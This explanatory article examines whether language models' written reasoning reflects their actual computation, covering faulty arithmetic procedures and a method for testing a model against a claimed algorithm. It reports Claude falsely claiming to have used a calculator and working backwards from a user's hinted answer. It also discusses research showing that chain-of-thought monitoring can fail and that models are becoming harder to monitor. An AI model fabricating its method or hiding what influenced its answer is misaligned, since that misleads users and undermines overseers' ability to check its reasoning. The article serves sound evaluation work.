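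A step's score is the average size of the two effects. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not. The score is then (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative".

On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that people should be careful when reviewing chains of thought, because the reasoning may not be linked to the final output.

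These percentages probably overstate how many steps are useless. If a model has to answer straight after writing "6 × 47 = 282", it hasn't yet worked out 1,410, so it may be unlikely to write 1,692 whether the line reads 282 or 287. The line would then score near zero, even though the model needs it later. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways steps affect the answer.

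Removing steps from a finished solution has a similar weakness. Once a model has written "282 + 1,410 = 1,692", deleting the line that produced the 282 can't affect the answer much, even though the model may have needed that line to write the sum.

Other results from the same study are harder to explain this way. After Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened reasoning, its average response on the competition problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is about a third.) The model evidently didn't need some of the text it used to write.

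They also put errors into the earlier steps of a model's work and found cases where the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on those errors. When they altered its activations so that it paid more attention to the check, it corrected up to about half of these answers.

### A square root and two cosines

Editing a step can show whether the answer depends on it, but not where the step came from. Lindsey and colleagues used their maps of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features to compare three pieces of reasoning that differ in where their steps came from.

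In one example, Claude wrote that it had found the square root of 0.64 by working out the square root of 64, and it had. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, though their method could have missed one, and concluded that Claude had probably guessed.

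In the third, Claude needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. When they made the same change in the square-root problem, Claude still found that the square root of 64 is 8.

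The backwards reasoning might well have passed an edit test. If someone had changed 0.8 to 0.6, Claude could have multiplied 0.6 by 5 and answered 3. That would show that the answer depended on the written cosine, but not that Claude had taken the cosine from the answer in the user's hint. Changing the hint showed where the cosine came from, because a hint shouldn't affect a cosine's value.

### What an edit cannot settle

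A model may notice the edit and correct for it. In Hong and colleagues' format, the models wrote "(6 × 47)" next to the first partial product, so a model that reads 287 there could tell that the number is wrong. If it silently uses 282 instead, it will write 1,692, just as it would if it had remembered the answer. More capable models are presumably better at spotting such errors, which may partly explain why Qwen3-14B followed the changed numbers less often than the smaller model.

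The edited text is also unlike what the model would normally write, especially when the second partial product is changed. That product is a multiple of 30, so it should end in 0, but a change of between 1 and 9 always gives it a different last digit. A model might be less likely to rely on such a number than on its own working, or might follow it only because it came last in the text. Either way, its response to a planted mistake may not show what it does on an ordinary problem.

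A written step can accurately report work that doesn't affect the answer. Someone who has worked out that 47 × 36 = 1,692 might check it by dividing 1,692 by 36. Changing a number in the written check might not change their answer, even though they did the check. Lanham and colleagues similarly say that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer may still accurately describe how the model reached it. Reasoning that does influence the answer may also leave out something important.

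Finally, a model can use two methods at once. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified Texas and then Austin, but it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. If a written step supports only one of the two methods, changing it may not change the answer, even though the model was using the step.

### When a model cannot do without the steps

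Many of these problems arise because the model could have found the answer without its written steps. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that this also explained the known cases of misleading chains of thought, where the model could have had the answer already and written the reasoning to justify it. They expected the reasoning to be much more informative when a task is too hard to do without written steps, because the model can't have the answer in advance.

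Theory gives some support for this because, as Nwadike and colleagues note, a single pass can do only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier results. Two-digit multiplication needs only a few, which may be why the models' answers so often didn't depend on their written working. With numbers of ten or twenty digits, the answers would probably have to depend on it more.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, agree that it matters whether a model needs its written steps, but show that this isn't enough to make monitoring them reliable. A model might need the steps for one part of a problem while something else influences the answer without appearing in the text. In their example, a model diagnosing a patient has to write out laboratory values in familiar units, but can take the patient's age into account in a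 single pass.

They tested this on difficult medical diagnoses. They counted the written steps as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without them. Then they compared how often the model was right when the prompt included a fact about the patient and when it did not:

minimum share of right answers influenced by the fact = (rate with it − rate without it) / rate with it

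If, for example, a model was right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, that information must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers in the first group. The measured minimum was 19% for sex and 24% for one clinical fact, yet the models' reasoning almost never mentioned that either had influenced the diagnosis. This comparison works only for groups of responses, so it can't show which particular diagnoses the model would have got right anyway.

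Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be reliable about something only if the model has to work on it for enough consecutive passes. Running a long algorithm comes closer to meeting this condition than taking account of a patient's sex, because the model has to keep updating the same values. Even then, the model could record those values in a form that people can't read or would misread.

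Models are also getting better at doing without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take those students about 6 minutes.

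## Wrong algorithms learned in training

When a model answers without showing its working, nobody can check its method by reading it. Teachers have the same problem with pupils who hand in only answers. Researchers have studied pupils' arithmetic errors since at least the 1920s, and by the late 1970s some were using computers to work out which faulty procedure would produce a pupil's answers.

One such procedure is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. It correctly gives 26 for 58 − 32, but it also gives 26 for 52 − 38, where the answer is 14. A pupil who uses it can get full marks until the class reaches problems that need borrowing.

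### Pupils who follow the wrong rule

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described a large collection of these procedures in 1978 and called them "bugs", after faults in computer programs. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit whenever a column added up to 10 or more. For 87 + 93 he wrote 11, because 7 + 3 and 8 + 9 both give a carry of 1. His teacher believed for much of the school year that he made mistakes at random.

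The boy also did a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, and answered 3,191. He had correctly worked out which numbers to add and then applied his usual rule, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

Some pupils do well in mathematics while using false rules. In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) interviewed Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher regarded him as one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny worked alone through printed exercises and tests, and moved on whenever at least 80% of his answers matched the answer key. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the numerator and denominator and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5.

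To multiply decimals, Benny multiplied the digits as whole numbers, then counted the decimal places in the question to decide where to put the point. This method is correct, and it gave him .024 for .2 × .3 × .4. He placed the point the same way when adding, so he got .07 for .3 + .4.

Benny's marks made his rules look better than they were, because when he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own answers to fit.

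### Slips, bugs and gaps

A slip is a careless error, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3, and someone who makes one may still know the right procedure. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) attribute a pupil's errors to a bug, or faulty procedure, only if that procedure reproduces the pupil's answers to a whole test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will write 57 for 81 − 38.

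By 1982, computer analysis of thousands of pupils' work had identified 76 subtraction bugs, according to VanLehn's *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987). But many pupils' errors don't fit any known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half of the children they analysed.

Some pupils also switch from one bug to another, even in the middle of a test. VanLehn attributes this to a gap in their procedure. When they reach it, they get stuck and improvise a way to continue. One pupil dealt with the same gap in three different ways on a single test, and one of them happened to be correct.

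### A small model that loses the carry

Language models can learn faulty procedures too. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, then figured out how it did so. Like the Qwen model that Wen and colleagues studied, it writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out each carry in advance.

The model computes each middle digit from three columns. It adds the two digits in the digit's own column, then adds a carry if the next column to the right totals 10 or more, or if it totals exactly 9 and the column after it totals 10 or more.

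This works for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555, where the columns total 9, 9 and 10. To get the thousands digit, the model would have to carry a 1 from the units through both 9s, but its rule covers only the two 9s. Followed exactly, the rule gives 0 instead of 1,000. Quirke and Barez predicted from the mechanism that the model would be unreliable on such sums, and their tests confirmed it. A later paper, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), gives the example of 77778 + 22222, where the carry runs through four columns.

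The rule fails when a carry has to pass through at least two columns that total 9. Two random digits have a 45% chance of totaling 10 or more, which produces a carry, and a 10% chance of totaling exactly 9. In a five-digit sum, a carry can start in any of the three rightmost columns and still have two columns to pass through, so the estimated chance of failure is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1², or 1.35%. This only roughly matches the model's measured accuracy of about 99%, because the model uses a somewhat different method for the leading digits.

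### Looking one digit ahead

Quirke and Barez's model only did addition, but in *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found a similar weakness in general language models, which learn to add from ordinary text. They propose that these models look only one column ahead. That is enough to find the carry into the hundreds in 147 + 293, because the tens total 13. In 147 + 255, the tens total 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that looks only at the tens has to guess.

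To test this, they gave the models 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
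| Tens total 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors are where Baeumel and colleagues predicted, but the models do better than guessing. A model that ignored the units couldn't tell the last two kinds of sum apart. If it carried in 60% of them, it would get 60% of one kind right and 40% of the other, so its two scores would add up to 100%. The actual scores add up to between 143% and 174%, so the models must get some information from the units, though not enough to be reliable. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit, linear probes could also identify the answer's units digit up to 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

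Baeumel and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231, and replaced the activity of neurons linked to the tens digit with activity from a sum with a carry, such as 347 + 482. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 50 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 49.

These models' errors would not count as bugs by Brown and VanLehn's standard, because one can predict which sums are difficult for them but not which answers will be wrong. The models are more like VanLehn's pupils with a gap in their procedure. When the tens digits add up to 9, the model has no reliable way to continue, though it sometimes produces the right digit.

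The gap matters more when adding more numbers. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model looking one column ahead would get the first digit right about 88% of the time with four numbers and 61% with nine. The models' accuracy declined in much the same way, but was lower than calculated for the longest lists.

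### Comparing centimetres and metres

Language models also seem to use an unreliable rule for comparing measurements. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other, and much worse when the two were close.

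The comparison can be exact even if a model treats numbers and units separately. With logarithms to base 10, the correct calculation for this example is

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

The first two terms compare the numbers and the last two compare the units, in metres. The result is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. A model that computed both differences precisely and added them would always be right.

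The models seem to rely on crude clues, such as which number is larger and which unit is larger. Those two clues are the same whether 1.2 m is compared with 110 cm or 130 cm, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer. Sasaki and colleagues tested how well various clues predicted Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences when two metric lengths were close. The two crude clues explained 76% of the variation. The precise differences explained only 6%, and the lengths converted to a common unit explained about 3%.

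The researchers could also change the models' answers by altering the activations that represented the differences in number and unit, which worked better than altering the ones that represented the converted quantities. They caution that their results don't rule out other explanations, and they studied only short answers without written reasoning.

### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

A test made of random sums will contain very few of the hardest ones. For a carry to run from the units of a five-digit sum through all four other columns, the units have to total 10 or more and every other column has to total exactly 9. If leading zeros are allowed, the probability is

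0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045

or 1 in about 22,000. (Quirke and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.002%.) The chance that 1,000 random sums include no such case is (1 − 0.000045)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 96%. A tester would need about 66,600 random sums for a 95% chance of meeting even one.

The problem gets worse with longer numbers. In a random ten-digit sum, the probability that a carry from the units column runs through every other column is 1 in 2.2 billion. A test of a million random sums would almost certainly not include such a case, so a model could get them all right and still fail whenever a carry runs that far.

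Carries that run through every column are rare in random sums but may be common in practice. For example, someone might divide a budget of 100,000 into 63,482 and 36,518 and ask a model to check the total. Adding these numbers produces a carry in every column, as does adding any two whole numbers that total 100,000, unless both end in 0.

Testers may also choose problems that are too much alike. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers had to find a simulated pupil's bug by giving it sums to solve. One team was told that the pupil's answer to 17 + 5 was 13. After trying some similar sums, they decided that whenever a column totalled more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of that total and wrote down the result. In 17 + 5, the units column totals 12, so the pupil would write 3 there and get 13.

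By that rule, the answer to 21 + 39 should have been 51, but the simulated pupil wrote 15. The team then tried 51 + 1,707, and the pupil answered 21. All three answers are what a pupil would get by adding up every digit in the question. Both rules gave the same answers to the team's first few sums, so with a real pupil, the team might have started correcting the wrong mistake.

### Where wrong algorithms come from

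Wrong rules can come from examples that fit more than one rule. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so they get 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256. VanLehn traced this to their textbooks, all of which introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. In those problems, the leftmost column is also the next column to the left. The examples didn't make the mistake inevitable, since only six of the 375 pupils with bugs in VanLehn's sample made it.

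The training data for Quirke and Barez's model did contain sums that contradicted its rule. If its 1.8 million training sums were random, about 24,000 would have needed a longer carry than the rule allows. But such sums were rare, and Quirke and Barez suspect that the model was too small to learn them as well as the common ones.

Rewarding right answers can also leave a wrong rule uncorrected. Erlwanger blamed Benny's mathematics programme for a testing system that "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained". Outcome-based rewards for language models have the same weakness.

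A model can also learn a faulty algorithm from faulty code. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. Programmers often calculate the middle position like this:

mid = (low + high) / 2

In Java, an ordinary integer can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. If a binary search adds a low position of 1.2 billion to a high position of 1.3 billion, the sum wraps around to −1,794,967,296, and the program looks for an item at a negative position. Joshua Bloch, who had written the binary search in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this bug for about nine years, during which few people had lists long enough to trigger it.

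A model trained on public code has probably seen many copies of that line. There is evidence that models repeat known bugs. In 2023, Kevin Jesse and colleagues studied simple one-line bugs that programmers had later fixed, and found that OpenAI's Codex and similar models were up to twice as likely to reproduce the bug as the correct line. Newer models may do better.

### How much harm they can do

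Slips in a long series of calculations partly cancel out, but the errors from a wrong algorithm may all be in the same direction. For example, subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column never gives an answer that is too small, so the total of many such subtractions will be too large. Repeating the question doesn't help much, because the model is likely to make the same mistake.

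An explanation does not always reveal a faulty method. Benny confidently and accurately described the rules he used, so anyone who asked him about .3 + .4 would soon have found the mistake. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 described a correct way to add, but not the method the model had used. If that method had been faulty, the explanation would have hidden the fault.

A wrong algorithm can also fail suddenly on a new kind of input. Llama-3 writes numbers in groups of three digits, so it produces the answer to a three-digit sum all at once. The smaller version made almost no mistakes on the sums in the table. With six-digit numbers, a carry sometimes must pass from one group to the next. The larger version, Llama-3-70B, got the thousands digit right 67% of the time when the carry came directly from the hundreds, but only 48% of the time when it started in the tens. It got only 79%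 right even with no carries, so looking too few columns ahead explains only some of its errors.

Current models can avoid the carrying problem by writing out a sum column by column from the right, or by using a calculator. The problem is probably more dangerous when a model does a small calculation as part of a longer task and nobody checks it.

### Which repairs work

*Training on the cases that fail.* Quirke and colleagues repaired the addition model by giving it a second layer and adding more of the rare long carries to its training data. Accuracy rose from about 99% to 99.9999%, or at most one error in a million sums. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But they could not reach even 99.999% with fewer than two layers, so extra examples alone would probably not have been enough.

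Extra teaching helped Benny less. Erlwanger worked with him on decimals and fractions for several weeks. Five weeks later, Benny correctly converted 29/10 to 2.9, but he still gave .07 for .3 + .4. He also gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10 and saw no contradiction, because one question used decimals and the other used fractions.

Measuring things made more of an impression on Benny. He knew that his height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30. Erlwanger reports that Benny seemed determined to find out why.

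In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school mathematics problems and compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps. Both led to about the same number of right answers, but feedback on answers alone left more of those answers with faulty reasoning. In their best results, 3.4% of right answers had a reasoning error, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work. Feedback on steps corrects the steps a model writes, but it may not improve the method the model uses when it answers immediately.

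Quirke and colleagues also worked out how their improved model adds. It labels each column as a definite carry (10 or more), a possible carry (exactly 9) or no carry (8 or less), and then combines the labels. In 55555 + 44445, the units column (5 + 5) is a definite carry and the other four (5 + 4) are possible carries, so all four become definite. This method is correct for numbers of any length. The researchers found it in all seven further models they trained, which added numbers of up to ten digits.

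They call these circuits "verified", meaning that experiments such as disabling parts of the model support their account of what each part does. This is strong evidence but not a mathematical proof, and gathering it took a lot of work even for a two-layer model that can only add.

Quirke and colleagues hoped that others could build verified circuits into larger models. The team copied addition models into bigger ones and trained those to subtract as well. Some of the combined models made at most one error in a million, and others about one in 100,000. But most of the copied parts began handling subtraction too, and accuracy fell when the team tried to keep those parts unchanged. The original checks therefore don't automatically apply to the combined models, which the team had only partly verified.

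*Running real code.* Having a computer run the model's program greatly improved accuracy in Tong and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the program itself. The repair for binary search is to write

mid = low + (high − low) / 2

which gives 1.25 billion in the example and never exceeds the limit. A test of the original line would reveal the bug only with a list of more than a billion items. In Python the original line is safe, because Python's integers have no maximum size, so a model could test its method in Python and then write the same bug in Java.

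## How to test a model against the algorithm it claims to run

Suppose someone asks a model for the GCD of 24 and 15. It correctly answers 3 and writes that it used Euclid's algorithm. The six steps below test whether it did, without access to the model's internals, though some require its written working. They also apply to any other algorithm that a program can run.

### 1. Turn the claim into an exact specification

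Several procedures go by the name of Euclid's algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, compare three. One divides and keeps the remainder. Another subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. A third finds the multiple of the smaller number that is nearest to the larger one, above or below it, and keeps the distance between them. On 24 and 15 they pass through different pairs:

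| Version | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Remainder | (24, 15), (15, 9), (9, 6), (6, 3), (3, 0) |
| Subtraction | (24, 15), (9, 15), (9, 6), (3, 6), (3, 3) |
| Nearest multiple | (24, 15), (15, 6), (6, 3), (3, 0) |

The nearest-multiple version needs a rule for ties. At the pair (15, 6), 15 is halfway between 12 and 18. Blass and colleagues take the lower multiple, which gives the line 15 = 2 × 6 + 3. Taking the upper multiple gives 15 = 3 × 6 − 3. Both choices lead to the same next pair, but a checker programmed to accept only one of these lines would reject the other.

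Blass and colleagues argue that no single definition of "the same algorithm" suits every purpose, and *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also treats the question as subjective. The tester therefore has to decide which variants to allow, preferably before seeing any results. Seiller (2026) points out in *Mathematical Informatics* that a program that finds each remainder by repeated subtraction also implements the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm, but the reverse isn't true, because there are other ways to find a remainder. So a trace that spells out each division as subtractions should pass a test for the remainder version, while a trace that divides leaves out steps that the subtraction version requires.

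In this example the claim is about the remainder version. The model may start with either number and may write out a division as subtractions, but it must continue until the remainder is 0.

### 2. Write a reference program and a checker

The reference program can be very short:

```
def euclid(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        q, r = divmod(a, b)
        print(a, "=", q, "×", b, "+", r)
        a, b = b, r
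    return a
```

For 24 and 15 it prints four lines and returns 3:

24 = 1 × 15 + 9

15 = 1 × 9 + 6

9 = 1 × 6 + 3

6 = 2 × 3 + 0

A checker that just compared the model's text with these lines would reject the permitted variants. It's better to test four things separately:

| Check | What the trace needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Every line has a readable dividend, quotient, divisor and remainder | "Both numbers contain a 3" |
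| Rule | Each remainder is smaller than its divisor, the next line divides the old divisor by the remainder, and the trace stops at 0 | 24 = 1 × 15 + 9, then 24 = 2 × 9 + 6 |
| Arithmetic | Both sides of each line are equal | 24 = 1 × 15 + 8 |
| Match | The first line uses the numbers in the question | 42 = 2 × 15 + 12 |

A real alternative algorithm could produce the failure in the "rule" row. Blass and colleagues describe a method that keeps dividing the two original numbers by the latest remainder. For 24 and 15, it computes 24 = 1 × 15 + 9, then 24 = 2 × 9 + 6, then 15 = 2 × 6 + 3. The remainders are 9, 6 and 3, the same as Euclid's, so a tester who asked only for the remainders couldn't tell the methods apart. They think this is a different algorithm from Euclid's, though they don't guarantee that everyone would agree.

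A trace can pass the first three checks and fail the last:

42 = 2 × 15 + 12

15 = 1 × 12 + 3

12 = 4 × 3 + 0

This run follows Euclid's algorithm correctly and reaches the right answer, 3, but the model swapped the digits of 24, so it ran the algorithm on 42 and 15 instead of 24 and 15.

A test needs to check which method a model used, as well as whether its equations and steps are correct. Hegde (2026) found in *Detection Is Not Enough* that 67.1% of the wrong solutions LLaMA-2-7B-chat gave to school mathematics problems contained no false equation. A model can also use the wrong method without making a mistaken step. For example, 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 and 15 = 3 × 5 are both true, but a model that writes them is factoring, even if it claims to run another algorithm. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a problem by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval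 to close in on a number, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. A checker that looked only for bad steps passed 14.7% of the solutions that had substituted another method, and flagged 53.0% of the honest ones for small slips.

The checker needs testing too. It should accept every trace from the reference program and reject copies with planted faults of each kind.

### 3. Choose inputs on which rival rules disagree

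One rival procedure is to subtract the smaller number from the larger once and give the difference as the GCD. If the numbers are g × m and g × n, where g is their GCD and m is larger than n, their difference is g × (m − n), which equals g only when m and n are consecutive. The procedure therefore works for 24 and 16, which are 8 × 3 and 8 × 2, but fails for 24 and 15, which are 3 × 8 and 3 × 5.

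Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, found another rival procedure by training small transformers to give the GCD of two numbers up to a million without writing any steps. The model that read ordinary decimal numbers learned a list of 13 divisors up to 100 (1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100), all recognisable from a number's last digits, and answered with the largest one that divided both inputs. It therefore answered 1 for nearly every pair whose GCD was 3, and 5 for nearly every pair whose GCD was 15.

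This model still got 84.7% of random pairs right, because most random pairs have a small GCD. The probability that two large random numbers have GCD k is about

6 / (π²k²)

which is 61% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 2. Adding up the probabilities for the 13 divisors gives about 84%. Charton therefore also used a test set in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common, and there the model got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right. Training on more small numbers raised its accuracy on random pairs to 97.6%, but it still got fewer than half of the GCDs right.

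A good test set includes pairs that separate both rivals from Euclid's algorithm:

| Pair | GCD | Subtract once | Charton's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 28, 21 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 40, 24 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 24, 15 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

To make a pair with a chosen GCD, pick two numbers that have no common factor and multiply both by it.

Factoring gives the same greatest common divisor as Euclid's algorithm, but the two methods are hard on different inputs. Factoring is easy for 1,024 and 729, which are powers of 2 and 3, while Euclid's algorithm needs seven divisions. For 31,210 and 10,403, Euclid's algorithm needs only two divisions, but factoring requires finding that 10,403 is 101 × 103. A model that makes more mistakes on pairs like the second than on pairs like the first is probably not using Euclid's algorithm. The second pair is also a good test of whether a model uses the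 subtraction version of the algorithm, which would need over 10,000 steps.

### 4. Vary the length and leave the familiar range

In Euclid's algorithm, the number of divisions can vary independently of the number of digits. The pair 10,946 and 5,472 needs two divisions, while 10,946 and 6,765 needs 19. The second pair consists of consecutive Fibonacci numbers, and a model might remember that their GCD is always 1. Multiplying both by 7 gives 76,622 and 47,355, which still need 19 divisions but have a GCD of 7.

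If a model gets 99% of divisions right and its errors are independent, it should complete 19 divisions without an error about 83% of the time, and its accuracy should fall gradually as the number of divisions grows. A gradual decline fits a model that runs the algorithm but makes occasional errors. If accuracy drops to almost nothing beyond some length, the model may be using a method that works only on short problems, or it may have stopped early. If accuracy depends on the number of digits and hardly at all on the number of divisions, the model may not be dividing repeatedly.

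Nwadike and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy under different limits on how much a model may write. A model that gets the pairs that take 19 divisions right when limited to three lines evidently doesn't need to write out every division.

Testers can keep the inputs unfamiliar by generating new ones. Nwadike and colleagues advise test makers to publish a program that does this, so that nobody has to rely on a fixed list.

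### 5. Edit a step

As in the multiplication test, the tester changes a written number and lets the model continue. After "24 = 1 × 15 + 9", the tester changes the 9 to 10. Euclid's algorithm then continues with 15 = 1 × 10 + 5 and 10 = 2 × 5 + 0, so a model that uses the written remainder should answer 5, while one that gives a memorized answer for 24 and 15 should still answer 3.

Some edits are uninformative because they leave the answer unchanged. For example, changing the 9 to 12 leads to 15 = 1 × 12 + 3 and 12 = 4 × 3 + 0, so the answer is still 3. The tester should first run the reference program from each edited line and discard these edits. It also helps to interrupt some traces without changing anything, to check whether the interruption itself affects the model.

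Nwadike and colleagues define the intervention faithfulness rate as the share of edits that have the expected effect, averaged over inputs. If a tester makes two edits on each of 20 pairs and 30 of the 40 edits produce the predicted answer, the rate is 75%.

Hegde's method tests a model's written steps without planting errors in them. It turns the steps into a small program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the new question. In one problem about selling eggs at $2 each, LLaMA's steps led to $82. With a price of $5 the same steps give $205, but the model answered $450, so it evidently hadn't followed those steps both times. When the two results matched, the original answer was right 60.6% of the time, versus 31.6% for all answers tested. Disagreement was weaker evidence. It also occurred for 45.5% of the right answers, mainly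 because the model often got the new question wrong.

A model that repeats the same wrong procedure will pass Hegde's test, which makes the test useful for finding wrong algorithms. If a model writes "24 − 16 = 8", the extracted program subtracts once. If the model then answers 9 for 24 and 15, the program has predicted its mistake.

For algorithms that loop, the tester has to use the reference program instead of one built from a trace. A trace with two divisions turns into a program that always makes two divisions, which is too few for 24 and 15.

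### 6. Ask for a changed algorithm

Tests with redefined symbols show that models can have trouble with unfamiliar rules. The tester can also change the rules of Euclid's algorithm, for example by asking the model to stop after two divisions and give the last remainder. For 24 and 15 the correct answer is 6, but a model that recites the usual procedure will answer 3.

Asking for the nearest-multiple version changes the first line from 24 = 1 × 15 + 9 to 24 = 2 × 15 − 6 but not the answer, so the tester has to score the trace.

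A harder test is to have the model run Euclid's algorithm on polynomials instead of whole numbers. Blass and colleagues point out that the algorithm also works there, with each remainder having a lower degree than the divisor. For x² − 3x + 2 and x² − 1, the first division leaves −3x + 3, which divides x² − 1 exactly. Ignoring the constant factor of −3, the greatest common divisor is x − 1. A model that can do this and explain why the degree has to fall knows more about the algorithm than how to repeat its steps, though a model that fails may still run it correctly on whole numbers.

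### Counting answers and traces together

Suppose the tester gives the model 200 different pairs and gets these results. The counts are invented for illustration.

| | Valid trace | Invalid trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 132 | 28 | 160 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

Accuracy is 160/200, or 80%. Among the 160 correct answers, 132 have valid traces, or 82.5%. The share of all traces that are valid, which Nwadike and colleagues call the verified solution rate, is 136/200, or 68%. They also suggest reporting the average share of valid steps, since a trace with one bad line out of four is very different from one in which all four are bad.

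We would expect the 132 right answers with valid traces from a model that runs Euclid's algorithm, but also from a model that already had the answer and wrote the trace without using it.

The 28 right answers with invalid traces could have several causes. The model may have remembered the answer, used another method, made a harmless slip, or used a variant that the tester forgot to allow. Looking at which check each trace failed helps identify the cause. If most traces failed on form, the checker may be wrong.

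A valid trace always ends at the GCD, so in the four cases with a valid trace and a wrong answer, the model's answer differed from the result of its own trace. The model may have miscopied that result or reached its answer some other way.

The 36 cases where both were wrong may be slips or may come from a wrong algorithm. The tester can check by comparing the wrong answers with the answers the rival rules would give. If the model answered 9 for (24, 15) and 16 for (40, 24), it was probably subtracting once.

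With a limited number of pairs, these percentages are only estimates. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true value:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For validity among correct answers, p is 0.825 and n is 160, so the interval is 75.9% to 87.6%. The interval for accuracy is 73.9% to 85.0%.

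Many textbooks use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It gives almost the same range as the Wilson interval in an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), where a model finds 264 of 300 items. But for a model that gets 50 out of 50 right, the simpler formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, while the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

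Both formulas assume the cases are independent. If the 200 results came from 20 pairs with ten attempts each, they would contain much less information, because attempts at the same pair tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could make the standard error more than three times as large. One remedy is to draw whole pairs at random, with all their attempts, recalculate the result, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the result varies. When *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) did something similar with repeated trials, the intervals for single models became about four times as wide.

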